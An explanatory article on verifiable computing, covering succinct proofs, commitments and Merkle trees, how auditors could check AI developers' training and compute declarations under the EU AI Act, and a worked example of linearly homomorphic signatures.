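# Verifying cryptographically that a remote party ran a declared computation, and the limits of homomorphic signatures

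## Checking a computation without repeating it

Verifiable computing is the study, within cryptography and complexity theory, of how one party can check a result that another party computed with much less computation than repeating the work. Some blockchains already depend on it, and researchers are trying to extend it to machine learning, where an outsider may want to confirm that a company ran the evaluation or training procedure it declared.

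A client sends a program and some data to a computer that someone else owns and gets back an answer. The answer may be wrong because a disk corrupted the data, the operator misconfigured the software, or the operator skipped the work and made up a plausible number. The client usually cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is correct.

Running the program again would expose most of these faults, but a client able to do that would not have rented the machine. Paying a second provider to repeat the job doubles the bill and helps only if the two providers fail independently. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, doubt that they do, since cloud platforms often share the same hardware and software. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, had already warned that a systematic error in the implementation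 will recur when the computation is repeated. Spot checks require less computation, but they reliably catch only frequent errors. If a job has a million items and the operator falsifies one, a client that recomputes a thousand items at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Special hardware can attest to the software it runs, but the client must then trust whoever made and guards the hardware.

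The cryptographic alternative is a certificate that arrives with the answer. The client can check it with little computation, and an operator with a wrong answer cannot produce a valid one. The client does not need to guess how the operator might fail or cheat, because the check rejects everything except correct behaviour.

### The claim and what a proof of it must guarantee

The prover runs the computation and wants others to believe the result, and the verifier checks it. In an AI audit, the prover is the trainer and the verifier is the auditor. The statement is the exact claim being checked, usually that program *p*, run on input *x*, gives output *y*. The verifier must have the program, the output, and either the input or a short fingerprint of it. "The model with these weights answers B to question 17" is a statement in this sense, but "this model is safe" is not.

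Many useful statements involve hidden data, which cryptographers call the witness. For example, a developer may want to show that some set of weights matching a published fingerprint gives answer B, without revealing the weights.

Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. If the client's program really gives 39 on the client's data, an operator who ran it must be able to get the client to accept 39. Soundness means that if the true output is 39 and the operator claims 40, the client accepts with only a small probability, whatever the operator tries. The main theorem in *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives perfect completeness and soundness 1/2, so a false claim could survive one run of the protocol half the time. A verifier can reduce that chance to 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, by running the protocol 40 times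 with fresh random challenges and accepting only if every run succeeds. Katz's *ZK Proofs* includes the small error in the definition, with a bound of 2^(−λ) for a security parameter λ that the parties can set as high as they like.

A proof is succinct if it is much shorter, and much faster to check, than the computation it covers. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) proposes a scheme in which the client's checking time grows with the length of the output and does not depend on how long the function took to compute. However, the client must first do a one-time preparation that takes work proportional to the size of the whole computation, so it saves work only when it sends many inputs through the same function.

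Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the most important example for AI: a model owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then proves that a given answer came from those weights without revealing them. The answer itself is public, and zero knowledge does not limit what an outsider can infer from many answers. Allen and colleagues also point out that the "zk" in the blockchain systems known as zkRollups is largely a misnomer, because their transactions are public and the systems need only the succinctness of the proofs.

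### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

Most proof systems require the program to be written as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications on numbers from a finite field, usually the integers modulo a prime. With the prime 97, for example, the field has the elements 0 to 96, and 50 + 60 = 13, because 110 leaves remainder 13 when divided by 97. Division is also exact. One half is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1. Nothing is rounded, unlike in the floating-point arithmetic of AI hardware.

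A circuit for (x₁ + x₂) · x₃ has one addition gate feeding one multiplication gate. Its depth, the longest chain of dependent operations, is 2. On the inputs 50, 60 and 3, with arithmetic modulo 97, the addition gate gives 13 and the multiplication gate gives 39. The list of values, 50, 60, 3, 13, 39, is the transcript of the run. If the operator claims that the output is 40, no list with those inputs and that output can satisfy both gates. Proving that a valid transcript exists is therefore enough to prove the output correct. The transcript itself would serve as evidence, but reading all of it takes the verifier as much work as the original run.

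The solution is to encode the transcript so that errors spread. Suppose it has a million values. The prover treats them as points on a polynomial of degree below one million and evaluates that polynomial at many further points. Two different polynomials of that degree agree at fewer than a million points, so in a field with 2 × 10¹⁸ elements, they agree at a random point with probability below one in a trillion. The single false item that escaped the spot check 999 times in 1,000 now changes almost the entire encoded string. The verifier can check a few random places with algebraic tests that tie the values there to the circuit's gates.

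Proof systems differ in how the verifier runs those tests. Goldwasser and colleagues use sum-check, which verifies a very large sum through a series of random challenges. For a circuit of size *S* and depth *d* on an input of length *n*, their verifier runs in time *n* · poly(*d*, log *S*). This time grows polynomially with depth but only polylogarithmically with size, so a wide, shallow computation is much faster to verify than a long sequential one of the same size. The result applies only to circuits regular enough to be generated from a short description. For an irregular circuit, the verifier has to read the whole circuit in advance, which takes as long as running it.

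### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The encoded string is longer than the transcript, so the verifier cannot store it. If the verifier instead asks for positions one at a time, a dishonest prover can adapt each answer to the question. The prover therefore has to commit to the string before the questions start.

A cryptographic hash function maps data of any length to a short string, typically 32 bytes, so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Publishing the hash of a file therefore serves as a commitment, because the publisher can later reveal the file but can't pass off another in its place. A bare hash hides the file's content poorly when the content is easy to guess. If the file holds only "yes" or "no", an observer can hash both words and compare. Committers therefore mix in a long random string before hashing, and reveal it along with the file.

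A Merkle tree extends the idea to many items at once. Take four records d₁ to d₄ and a hash function H. The committer hashes each record:

- h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

then hashes the results in pairs, and the pairs together:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The committer sends the verifier only the root. To show later that d₃ was the third record, the committer sends d₃ with the membership path h₄, h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃ = H(d₃), combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the root. Records d₁, d₂ and d₄ stay with the committer. The path grows by one hash each time the number of records doubles, so for 2²⁰ records (a little over a million) it has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

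In the early 1990s, Joe Kilian combined the tree with the encoded string in a protocol that Goldwasser and colleagues summarise. The prover writes out the encoded string, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root. The verifier names its random positions only after receiving the root. The prover reveals those positions with their membership paths, and the verifier checks the paths and then the algebra. To change an answer after seeing the positions, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

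### Proofs, arguments and what they assume

Pairs of inputs with the same hash do exist, because there are infinitely many inputs and only finitely many hashes. A prover with unlimited computing power could find such a pair and convince the verifier of a false statement. Cryptographers therefore distinguish a proof, which is sound against any prover, from an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. As Thaler describes it, an argument allows "proofs" of false statements to exist, so long as finding one takes an impractical amount of computing power. Kilian's protocol is an argument, while the interactive protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues is a proof.

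A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is an argument, though nearly everyone calls its output a proof. An argument is secure only against a prover with limited computing power, but that is usually good enough for an audit, since no trainer has unlimited computing power. The assumptions about how hard an argument is to forge matter more, and they come in two kinds that differ considerably.

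A falsifiable assumption is an assumption that no efficient attacker can win a specified game, in which a referee sets a challenge and can efficiently check whether the attacker has met it. One example is the assumption that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, which anyone could refute by producing such a pair.

Under a knowledge assumption, whenever an efficient program outputs an object of a certain form, a second efficient program with access to the first can extract the secret an honest party would have used to build that object. To refute the assumption, a critic would have to show that no extracting program exists, which a single example cannot do.

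Goldwasser and colleagues report that many two-message schemes for statements with a witness rely on non-falsifiable assumptions, and that Gentry and Wichs found barriers to doing better. For deterministic computations with no hidden part, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum later built a two-message scheme that relies on a more conventional assumption, the security of certain encryption or private-retrieval schemes. A proof about secret weights is the harder case because the weights are a hidden witness. Its designer will often rely on a knowledge assumption or treat a hash function as if it were perfectly random, as Silvio Micali did in 1994 to remove interaction altogether.

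### Origins

In 1991, Babai and colleagues set out the founding idea, that a single reliable PC could monitor many powerful but untrusted supercomputers. Their checker ran in time polynomial in the logarithm of the computation's length, provided that the input came in an error-correcting code, since a checker that reads so little would otherwise miss a slight change to the input. The proofs of that era were impractical, and Walfish and Blumberg estimate that they would have taken thousands of years to generate and check. In interactive proofs, even the honest prover needed more than polynomial time, until Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced a prover that does only polynomial work in the 2008 conference version of their paper. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno presented their scheme at the CRYPTO conference in 2010, and in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, a talk on the same work, Parno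 claims that it introduced and formally defined "verifiable computation". Working software followed within a few years, and in 2015 Walfish and Blumberg surveyed a group of implemented systems, some of them a trillion times faster than a naive version of the theory.

### Signed inputs and committed data

A verifier also has to know which data a computation used, and there are two ways to establish this. One is a digital signature. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to attach a short string to a file. Anyone with the public key can check the string, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a different file.

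Suppose a hospital signs its patient records, uploads them and deletes its own copy. If the server then returns an average, the hospital can't check it with ordinary signatures, which cover only the records. A homomorphic signature scheme lets the server turn the signatures on the records into a signature on the average, which the hospital can check without the records. Barbara (2019), in *Proof of All*, classes these schemes as verifiable computing protocols that are not universal.

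The other starting point is data that the prover supplies, such as a developer's model weights. No client has held the weights, so no client could have signed them. Instead, the developer commits to the weights and then proves statements about the committed weights. This gives the verifier less assurance than a signature, with which an outside party vouches that the records are the right ones. A commitment only stops the developer from switching the data afterwards. A developer could commit to a model that it never deploys, and every proof about that model would still pass. An AI evaluation can use both methods, with the author of the test signing the questions and the developer committing to the weights. The statement being proved must then identify both the signed questions and the committed weights.

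## What an audit of a training or evaluation run has to establish

A developer might tell a regulator, "We trained this model from scratch on the listed data, with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and it scored 12% on a test of bioweapons knowledge." This declaration contains claims about a program, a dataset, two sets of weights, an amount of work and a test score, and the developer could lie about just one of these. A proof system can't check the declaration as it stands, so the auditor has to split it into separate statements, each about committed data.

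### The separate statements

Training starts from a set of weights, usually random numbers, and changes them over a long series of steps. In each step the trainer's machines run a batch of examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. Write P for the training program, D for the data in order of use, W₀ for the starting weights, r for the random seed and W_T for the weights after T steps. The training claim is then

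- W_T = Train(P, D, W₀, r)

and the evaluation claim is

- s = Score(E, Q, W_T)

where Q is the set of test questions, E is the program that puts them to the model and marks the answers, and s is the declared score. The compute claim is a count of the operations in the first line.

| Part of the declaration | What to commit to | When | Who must not learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and architecture | Hash of a full specification of a training step, with number formats and seeds | Before training | Competitors, and usually the auditor |
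| Training data | Merkle root over the examples | Before training, or batch by batch if the run produces its own data | Competitors and the auditor |
| Starting weights | Merkle root of the weights, with the seed that generates them | Before the first step | Competitors and the auditor, if the weights come from an earlier model |
| Final weights | Merkle root of the weights | At the end of the run, before the trainer sees the test | Competitors and the auditor |
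| Compute | A cap, or a total | The cap before training, the total after it | Nobody, if the law makes the figure public |
| Evaluation result | Questions, marking program and test settings | Before the test author sees any answers | The trainer, until it has committed to the final weights |

The code is awkward to keep private. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the public proof or the verification algorithm encodes it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way around this. Their public program is a general checker that reads a private specification of the training step, and the auditor sees only a hash of the specification. An outsider could still infer the number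 of layers and the rough size of the model. Before training, the trainer publishes one short value that fixes three of the parts in the table:

- h = H(H(specification), root(D), root(W₀))

The timing of the commitment matters because a trainer who commits after the run can look for an innocent training history that fits the weights it already has. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested committing to the settings and data batches at the start, when the trainer does not yet know what weights the run will produce. He saw no obvious way to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts at a task become its training data. The natural substitute is to commit batch by batch, though this gives the trainer more room to adapt.

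A dataset commitment binds the trainer to a set of examples, but showing that the examples follow a rule about their content takes a further proof. For example, the rule might be that a public classifier flags no more than a stated fraction of them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that combines the commitment and the proof for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A trainer who swaps in a forbidden example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings would fail the check. The proof reveals four short digests, the declared budgets and the fact that the run met its policy, but hides the examples, the gradients and the optimizer's internal state.

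An audit has to establish where a run's starting weights came from. Otherwise, a trainer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous run's final weights. Shavit proposes requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a known pseudorandom generator and a short seed, so that the auditor can check them later. Fine-tuning cannot meet that rule, so its starting weights should match the committed final weights of an earlier audited run.

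The statements proved about training and evaluation must contain the same root for the final weights, and so must any later proof about the model that customers use. Otherwise, the training proof can cover model A and the evaluation proof model B, and both can pass without showing the auditor how B was trained. The evaluation score also depends on the prompts, tools and surrounding software. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes these in a sample agreement under which developers commit to every intermediate version of a model without revealing it.

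An auditor may not need all of this. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs that certify only a property of training. One proof of the second kind shows that a committed model reaches a claimed objective value on inputs the auditor chose, and the computation it requires does not depend on how long training took. Because it concerns only the finished weights, it does not establish which data or how much compute produced them.

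### A compute claim worked through

In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Each weight accounts for about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model processes the text, and for about four more operations when the trainer's machines work out how to change the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, this gives

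- 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the same total from Meta's report. It is nearly four times the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold, above which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold in a US executive order revoked in 2025.

To make this run appear to fall under the EU threshold, a trainer would have to understate the product by a factor of 3.8. It could declare 4.1 trillion tokens, perhaps by reporting the size of a dataset without saying that the run went over it several times, or it could declare 106 billion parameters. The parameter count is ambiguous in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Kimi K2 has roughly a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion per token, so the two counts differ by a factor of about 30. A trainer could also omit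 a phase, such as reinforcement learning after the main run, or count only the text the model learned from and ignore the text it generated during training. The 6 is also approximate, because it leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another and any operations that the chips repeat to save memory.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that three ways of under-declaring compute are easier to detect than a general deviation from the declared program: using a larger model, more data, or more training steps than declared. A larger model has weight arrays of the wrong shape, so it fails when the auditor asks to open the commitment. If the trainer uses α times the declared data, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the auditor's random checks should hit uncommitted examples. With α = 3.8, as in the Llama example, each check catches the trainer about 74% of the time, and four independent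 checks all miss with probability about 0.5%. Extra steps produce extra traffic between the machines, which a network monitor can count. These arguments assume that the auditor's checks and monitor cover the hardware that did the work.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Shavit puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B would need about 27 days at full speed. Real clusters run well below their peak, so the auditor also has to know the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips reached. If a trainer declares 20% utilisation when its chips reached 40%, it hides half of the computation.

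### Lower bounds and upper bounds

To prove that at least 10²⁵ operations went into a model, the trainer can present a run of that size and prove its steps. The claim holds even if the trainer leaves out other operations, since they could only raise the total. The remaining assumption is that nobody could have produced the same transcript with much less computation, for example by repeating one batch and copying the results.

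A claim that at most 10²⁵ operations went into the model is harder, because omissions are how a trainer would cheat. The proof has to leave no room for earlier work. The starting weights must come from a seed, and an unbroken chain of steps must lead from them to the final weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add a running total to this chain:

- F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ the declared cap

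The proof for each training step updates a running total of compute and fails if that total exceeds the cap. This can bound the compute used in one declared chain of training steps. It does not count abandoned trial runs used to choose the settings, or the compute another large model used to generate some of the training data. A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify whether those count.

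An auditor can need both an upper bound on the operations in each run, to enforce a threshold, and a lower bound on the work each declared run did, to account for a cluster's capacity. Suppose a cluster can do 10²⁶ operations in the period under review, and its owner uses 6 × 10²⁵ on a declared run and 4 × 10²⁵ on a secret one. The owner has a reason to overstate the declared run, because reporting 10²⁶ operations for it would leave no capacity unexplained.

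### Declared and undeclared compute

The secret run in that example is a separate problem from the accuracy of the declared one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four goals for a verifier:

- Declared uses are accurate: the developer really did the training or other work it reported.
- Declared uses have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a risk evaluation.
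- Declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

"Declared" here means self-reported, preferably through technology that protects confidential information. "Large-scale" use means as much computation as thousands of high-end AI chips could do over multiple months. If all four goals are met, every large-scale use of AI compute complies with the rules. A proof that W_T came from the committed program and data helps meet the accuracy goal. A proof that W_T has a certain score, or that the running total stayed under a cap, helps meet the goal on required properties.

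Neither proof can establish that a cluster did nothing else. A training proof shows that a valid run with these commitments exists, which remains true if the same chips trained a second model at night or if the developer owns another data centre abroad. To establish anything about all runs, the verifier needs a complete list of the hardware and of what ran on it. A proof can show that every item on a list obeys a rule, but evidence that the list is complete has to come from outside the proof. Baker and colleagues consider security features in the chips, network taps, power sensors, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as sources of this evidence. Many of the technical options do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested.

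A cheater will choose the verification goal at which detection is least likely, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole regime as only as strong as its weakest goal. If a verifier would catch a false training declaration 99.99% of the time and a hidden cluster 20% of the time, the overall detection rate is close to 20%, and better cryptography would not raise it. A cheater could also split undeclared work between a known cluster and a hidden one so that each part is too small to count as large. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each goal at half the overall threshold.

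Verifying only the declared runs may still be enough for a developer that wants to back up a specific claim about a specific model to a customer or regulator. Cankaya argues that knowing total training compute, or how compute is split between training and other uses, would not be enough to guard against covert development. He wants evidence that identifies each workload.

### Shavit's 2023 framework

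Shavit had already tried to cover undeclared runs in 2023. His design had three stages:

- On the chip, firmware would save a copy of the model weights in memory at random times and record its hash.
- At the data centre, the trainer would keep a training transcript, with data, settings and intermediate weights, and would have to explain each recorded hash by a matching transcript.
- In the supply chain, governments would track each specialised chip from the factory to its owner, so that inspectors could pick chips at random.

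The point of the random inspections is that one chip can expose a whole run. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations spread over a year. The run needs about 314 chips, or 0.31% of the stock. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one copy from the past 30 days. Each random inspection therefore finds evidence with probability q ≈ 0.003, and the inspector wants

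- (1 − q)ˢ ≤ 0.1

for a 90% chance of detection, which gives s ≈ 771 inspections a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, about 30 times smaller, the number rises to some 24,300. Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ operations, against the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a copy of the weights from the first half of such a run proves no violation.

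The design left large gaps. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Firmware could not reliably distinguish AI training from climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. Nobody had a secure way to test whether a transcript was genuine, and researchers had broken earlier heuristics. Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for large training runs and relied instead on repeating parts of the training in a secure facility. As a first step, he proposed that companies voluntarily publish hashes of their transcripts, but he conceded that this would not show they had trained nothing else.

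### What the law now asks for

The EU AI Act is a current reason for such audits. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

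The European Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information, one on safety, security and external evaluations and the other on copyright and summaries of training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. Arab 48 notes that a request does not imply a breach.

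These powers make a false declaration riskier for the developer, but they do not give the Commission a technical way to check a compute figure. Testing the finished model can't reveal how many operations produced it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that enforcement of the threshold still depends on self-reporting by trainers, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act, but a regulator has few ways to learn of an undeclared model that its owner keeps in-house.

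Later changes in 2026 left this position largely unchanged. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still listed the duties on general-purpose models and the power to fine their providers as applicable in late November. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the Omnibus provisions that took effect on 2 December concern sexual imagery and the marking of AI-generated content.

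### A checklist for judging schemes

The statements above, and the practical limits on any audit, lead to five demands on a verification scheme:

- Binding: the trainer must fix the code, data and starting weights before it knows which parts the auditor will check, and the training and evaluation statements must refer to the same final weights.
- Privacy: the auditor should learn the agreed result and little else. The weights, the data and preferably the architecture stay with the trainer, and the test questions stay secret until the trainer has committed to its model.
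- Low overhead: Shavit thought that trainers would accept an extra 1% on the cost of training compute much more readily than 20%. Cankaya wants the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. A scheme should state its cost on the training machines separately from its cost on any proving machines.
- Repeatability: an honest trainer must be able to reproduce the values it committed to, although two runs of the same training on GPUs can drift apart. A mismatch may also come from a hardware fault, so the parties need an agreed way to tell an error from fraud.
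- Coverage of distributed runs: large models train on thousands of chips, sometimes in several data centres. The 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning after the main run, training across data centres, or traffic between chips in the same server.

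## Linearly homomorphic signatures and what they can certify

Some figures in an audit are sums of readings from a trusted device, such as the total hours worked by all the chips in a data centre. If the device signs its readings, a homomorphic signature scheme lets the operator certify the total without handing over the individual readings. A linearly homomorphic scheme does this only for weighted sums. Desmedt suggested combinable signatures in 1993, and Johnson and colleagues formalised them in 2002 (Hondelink, 2022, *Linearly Homomorphic Signature Schemes*).

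### Four algorithms and a definition of forgery

Boneh and Freeman (2011), in *Homomorphic Signatures for Polynomial Functions*, define a homomorphic signature scheme by four algorithms:

- Generate keys: produce a secret key for the signer and a public key for everyone else. The public key also fixes which functions the scheme supports.
- Sign: from the secret key, a dataset label, a value and its position in the dataset, produce a signature on the value.
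- Evaluate: from the public key, the label, a function *f* and the signatures on the data, produce a signature on the result. This step does not use the secret key.
- Verify: from the public key, the label, the function *f*, a claimed result *y* and a signature, accept or reject.

The verifier has to supply *f* because the signature certifies a result together with how the operator obtained it, for example "11 is the sum of readings 1 and 2 under this label".

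Security is defined by a game in which an attacker chooses datasets and receives signatures on them, with each dataset signed under a fresh random label. The attacker then outputs a label, a function *f*, a value *y* and a signature, and wins if the verifier accepts them and either the signer never used that label or *y* differs from *f* of the data signed under it. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. An operator with signatures on 4 and 7 can therefore get a signature on 11 as their sum, but not on 12.

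*Improved Security for Linearly Homomorphic Signatures* (Freeman, 2012) lets the attacker request signatures one value at a time, which adds a third way to cheat. The attacker can claim a result for a dataset the signer has only partly signed, although the missing values could change the result. Freeman proves that if a linear scheme prevents wrong results, it also prevents this.

The labels stop an operator from mixing datasets. Suppose a meter's first reading is 9 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday. Without labels, the operator could replace Monday's 9 with Tuesday's 2 and get a valid signature on a Monday total that is 7 too low. The meter could also prevent this by using a new key pair every day, but a new label is more convenient. The auditor must learn the correct label from the meter or another source it trusts.

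### Network coding, the original use

In network coding, routers send out weighted sums of the packets they receive instead of forwarding them unchanged. This can increase throughput and makes lost packets less of a problem. A receiver can rebuild a file of *m* blocks from any *m* correct packets, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others.

A single malicious router can ruin such a transfer, because honest routers downstream mix its corrupted packet into their own. Ordinary signatures on the packets do not help, since the packets that arrive are not the ones the sender signed. The receiver can use a signature on the whole file to check whether a rebuilt file is correct, but not to choose which packets to rebuild it from. If 40 packets arrive and the receiver needs 20, there are about 138 billion sets of 20 to try.

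Boneh, Freeman and colleagues gave a scheme in *Signing a Linear Subspace* (2009) that lets anyone combine the sender's signatures along with the packets. Routers and receivers can then check each packet separately and discard the bad ones.

### The scheme, step by step

The scheme uses three groups, which are sets whose elements anyone can multiply together, each with the same large prime number of elements. Raising an element *g* to a known power *x* is easy, but recovering *x* from *g* and *g*^*x* is infeasible, so *g*^*x* hides *x*. Others can still compute with these hidden exponents. Multiplying *g*^*a* by *g*^*b* gives *g*^(*a*+*b*), which adds two hidden numbers, and raising *g*^*a* to the power *c* multiplies a hidden number by a known one. Together, these operations can compute any weighted sum of hidden numbers with known weights.

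A pairing is a function *e* that takes one element from the first group and one from the second and returns an element of the third, so that

- e(g^a, h^b) = e(g, h)^(ab)

A pairing multiplies two hidden numbers without revealing either. It cannot then multiply the result by another hidden number, because the result lies in a third group and the pairing does not accept inputs from that group.

To create its keys, the signing device picks a secret number α and an element *h* of the second group, and publishes *h* and *u* = *h*^α. A public hash function maps the dataset label, paired with each of the positions 1, 2 and 3, to the elements H₁, H₂ and H₃ of the first group.

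Suppose the device reads 4 and 7. It extends each reading with entries that record its place in the dataset, giving the vectors (4, 1, 0) and (7, 0, 1). To sign a vector, it raises each H to the matching entry, multiplies the results and raises the product to the power α:

- σ₁ = (H₁^4 · H₂)^α
- σ₂ = (H₁^7 · H₃)^α

An auditor asks for twice the first reading plus three times the second. The untrusted operator computes 2 × 4 + 3 × 7 = 29 and combines the signatures, using the weights as exponents:

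- σ = σ₁^2 · σ₂^3 = (H₁^29 · H₂^2 · H₃^3)^α

This is exactly the signature that the device would have made on (29, 2, 3), although the operator does not know α. The operator sends 29 and σ. The auditor fills in the weights 2 and 3 that it asked for and checks that

- e(σ, h) = e(H₁^29 · H₂^2 · H₃^3, u)

α is in the exponent of σ on the left and of *u* on the right. The pairing brings it out of each exponent, so both sides equal e(H₁^29 · H₂^2 · H₃^3, h)^α. The auditor can check this equality without knowing the 4 or the 7.

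To pass off 30 as the result, the operator would have to multiply σ by H₁^α. It cannot get H₁^α by combining σ₁ and σ₂, because any combination that uses them also contains powers of H₂ or H₃. Without the extra entries, the signatures would be H₁^(4α) and H₁^(7α). The operator could then compute σ₁^2 / σ₂ = H₁^α and use it to sign any number.

The remaining way to forge a signature is to compute H₁^α from H₁, *h* and *u* = *h*^α. Cryptographers call this the co-computational Diffie-Hellman problem and assume it is infeasible to solve. Boneh and colleagues prove that, if the hash function behaves like a random function, any successful forger could be turned into an algorithm that solves this problem almost as often as the forger succeeds. With 128-bit labels, a million signed datasets and 2⁶⁰ hash evaluations by the attacker, the two success rates differ by at most about 2⁻⁴⁸. The proof covers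 a slightly faster variant, but they state that the version above is also secure.

### What the auditor still learns

The auditor can learn something about the readings from the number 29 alone. If the readings are non-negative whole numbers, only five pairs fit: (1, 9), (4, 7), (7, 5), (10, 3) and (13, 1). If the auditor also asks for the plain sum and gets 11, it can solve two equations for the two readings. A receiver in network coding rebuilds a file in the same way. The operator and auditor therefore have to agree in advance on which sums the auditor may request.

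A scheme is context hiding if a derived signature reveals nothing about the data beyond what the result reveals. In the weak form that Boneh and Freeman define, an attacker chooses two datasets that give the same results and sees signatures derived from one of them. The attacker cannot tell which dataset was used, even with the secret key, as long as the original signatures stay private. Strong context hiding holds even when the attacker sees the original signatures, and complete context hiding holds even when the attacker has altered them, provided they still pass verification. Attrapadung, Libert and Peters, in *Efficient Completely Context-Hiding Quotable and Linearly Homomorphic Signatures*, say that the 2009 scheme is completely context hiding. Each vector in that scheme has only one valid signature, so a derived signature is identical to a fresh one.

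### Why there is no signature on 4 × 7

Multiplying σ₁ by σ₂ adds the exponents, which gives a signature on (11, 1, 1), the sum. The operator knows the readings, so it could also raise σ₁ to the seventh power and get a valid signature on (28, 7, 0). 28 is the correct product of the two readings, but the signature certifies only that it is seven times the first reading. The operator would have to reveal the 7 as a weight, and the auditor would have no evidence that it equals the second reading.

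No fixed weights c₁ and c₂ make c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ equal x₁x₂ for all readings, because the readings 1 and 1 would require c₁ + c₂ = 1, while 2 and 2 would require c₁ + c₂ = 2. The pairing can multiply two hidden numbers once, but the verification equation already uses that multiplication for α.

### What weighted sums cover

Totals and weighted sums are linear, and so are averages, since the operator can certify the total and anyone can divide it by the number of readings. Freeman adds Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies, and least-squares fits. Fitting a line to a year of daily temperatures is linear in the temperatures because the dates are public constants. If the signer must sign both coordinates of each point, Boneh and Freeman need polynomials of degree three. *Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) applies the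 2009 scheme to cloud storage, with the blocks of a client's file in place of packets.

Suppose, for example, that in an AI audit a tamper-resistant meter signs the hours that each of a data centre's 16,384 chips worked in September, under a label naming the site and the month. The auditor asks for the total with weight 1 for every chip, so the operator cannot leave out a busy chip, and the label prevents it from substituting a chip's counter from a quiet August. If the site has several chip models, the auditor can weight the hours by each model's publicly rated speed. It cannot weight them by measured speeds that the meter has also signed, because that would require multiplying two signed values.

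The total would be only as reliable as the meter and the list of chips. The 2009 scheme combines signatures made with a single key, so if each chip signed its own readings, all the chips would need the same secret key, and anyone who extracted it from one chip could forge readings for all of them. Multi-key schemes combine signatures from different signers, and *Homomorphic Signatures* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes them as increasingly important for decentralised settings.

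In this example, verifying the total takes the auditor more work than adding 16,384 numbers, because it has to hash the label with every chip's position and combine more than 16,000 group elements. But the message is much shorter, and the operator keeps the individual readings private.

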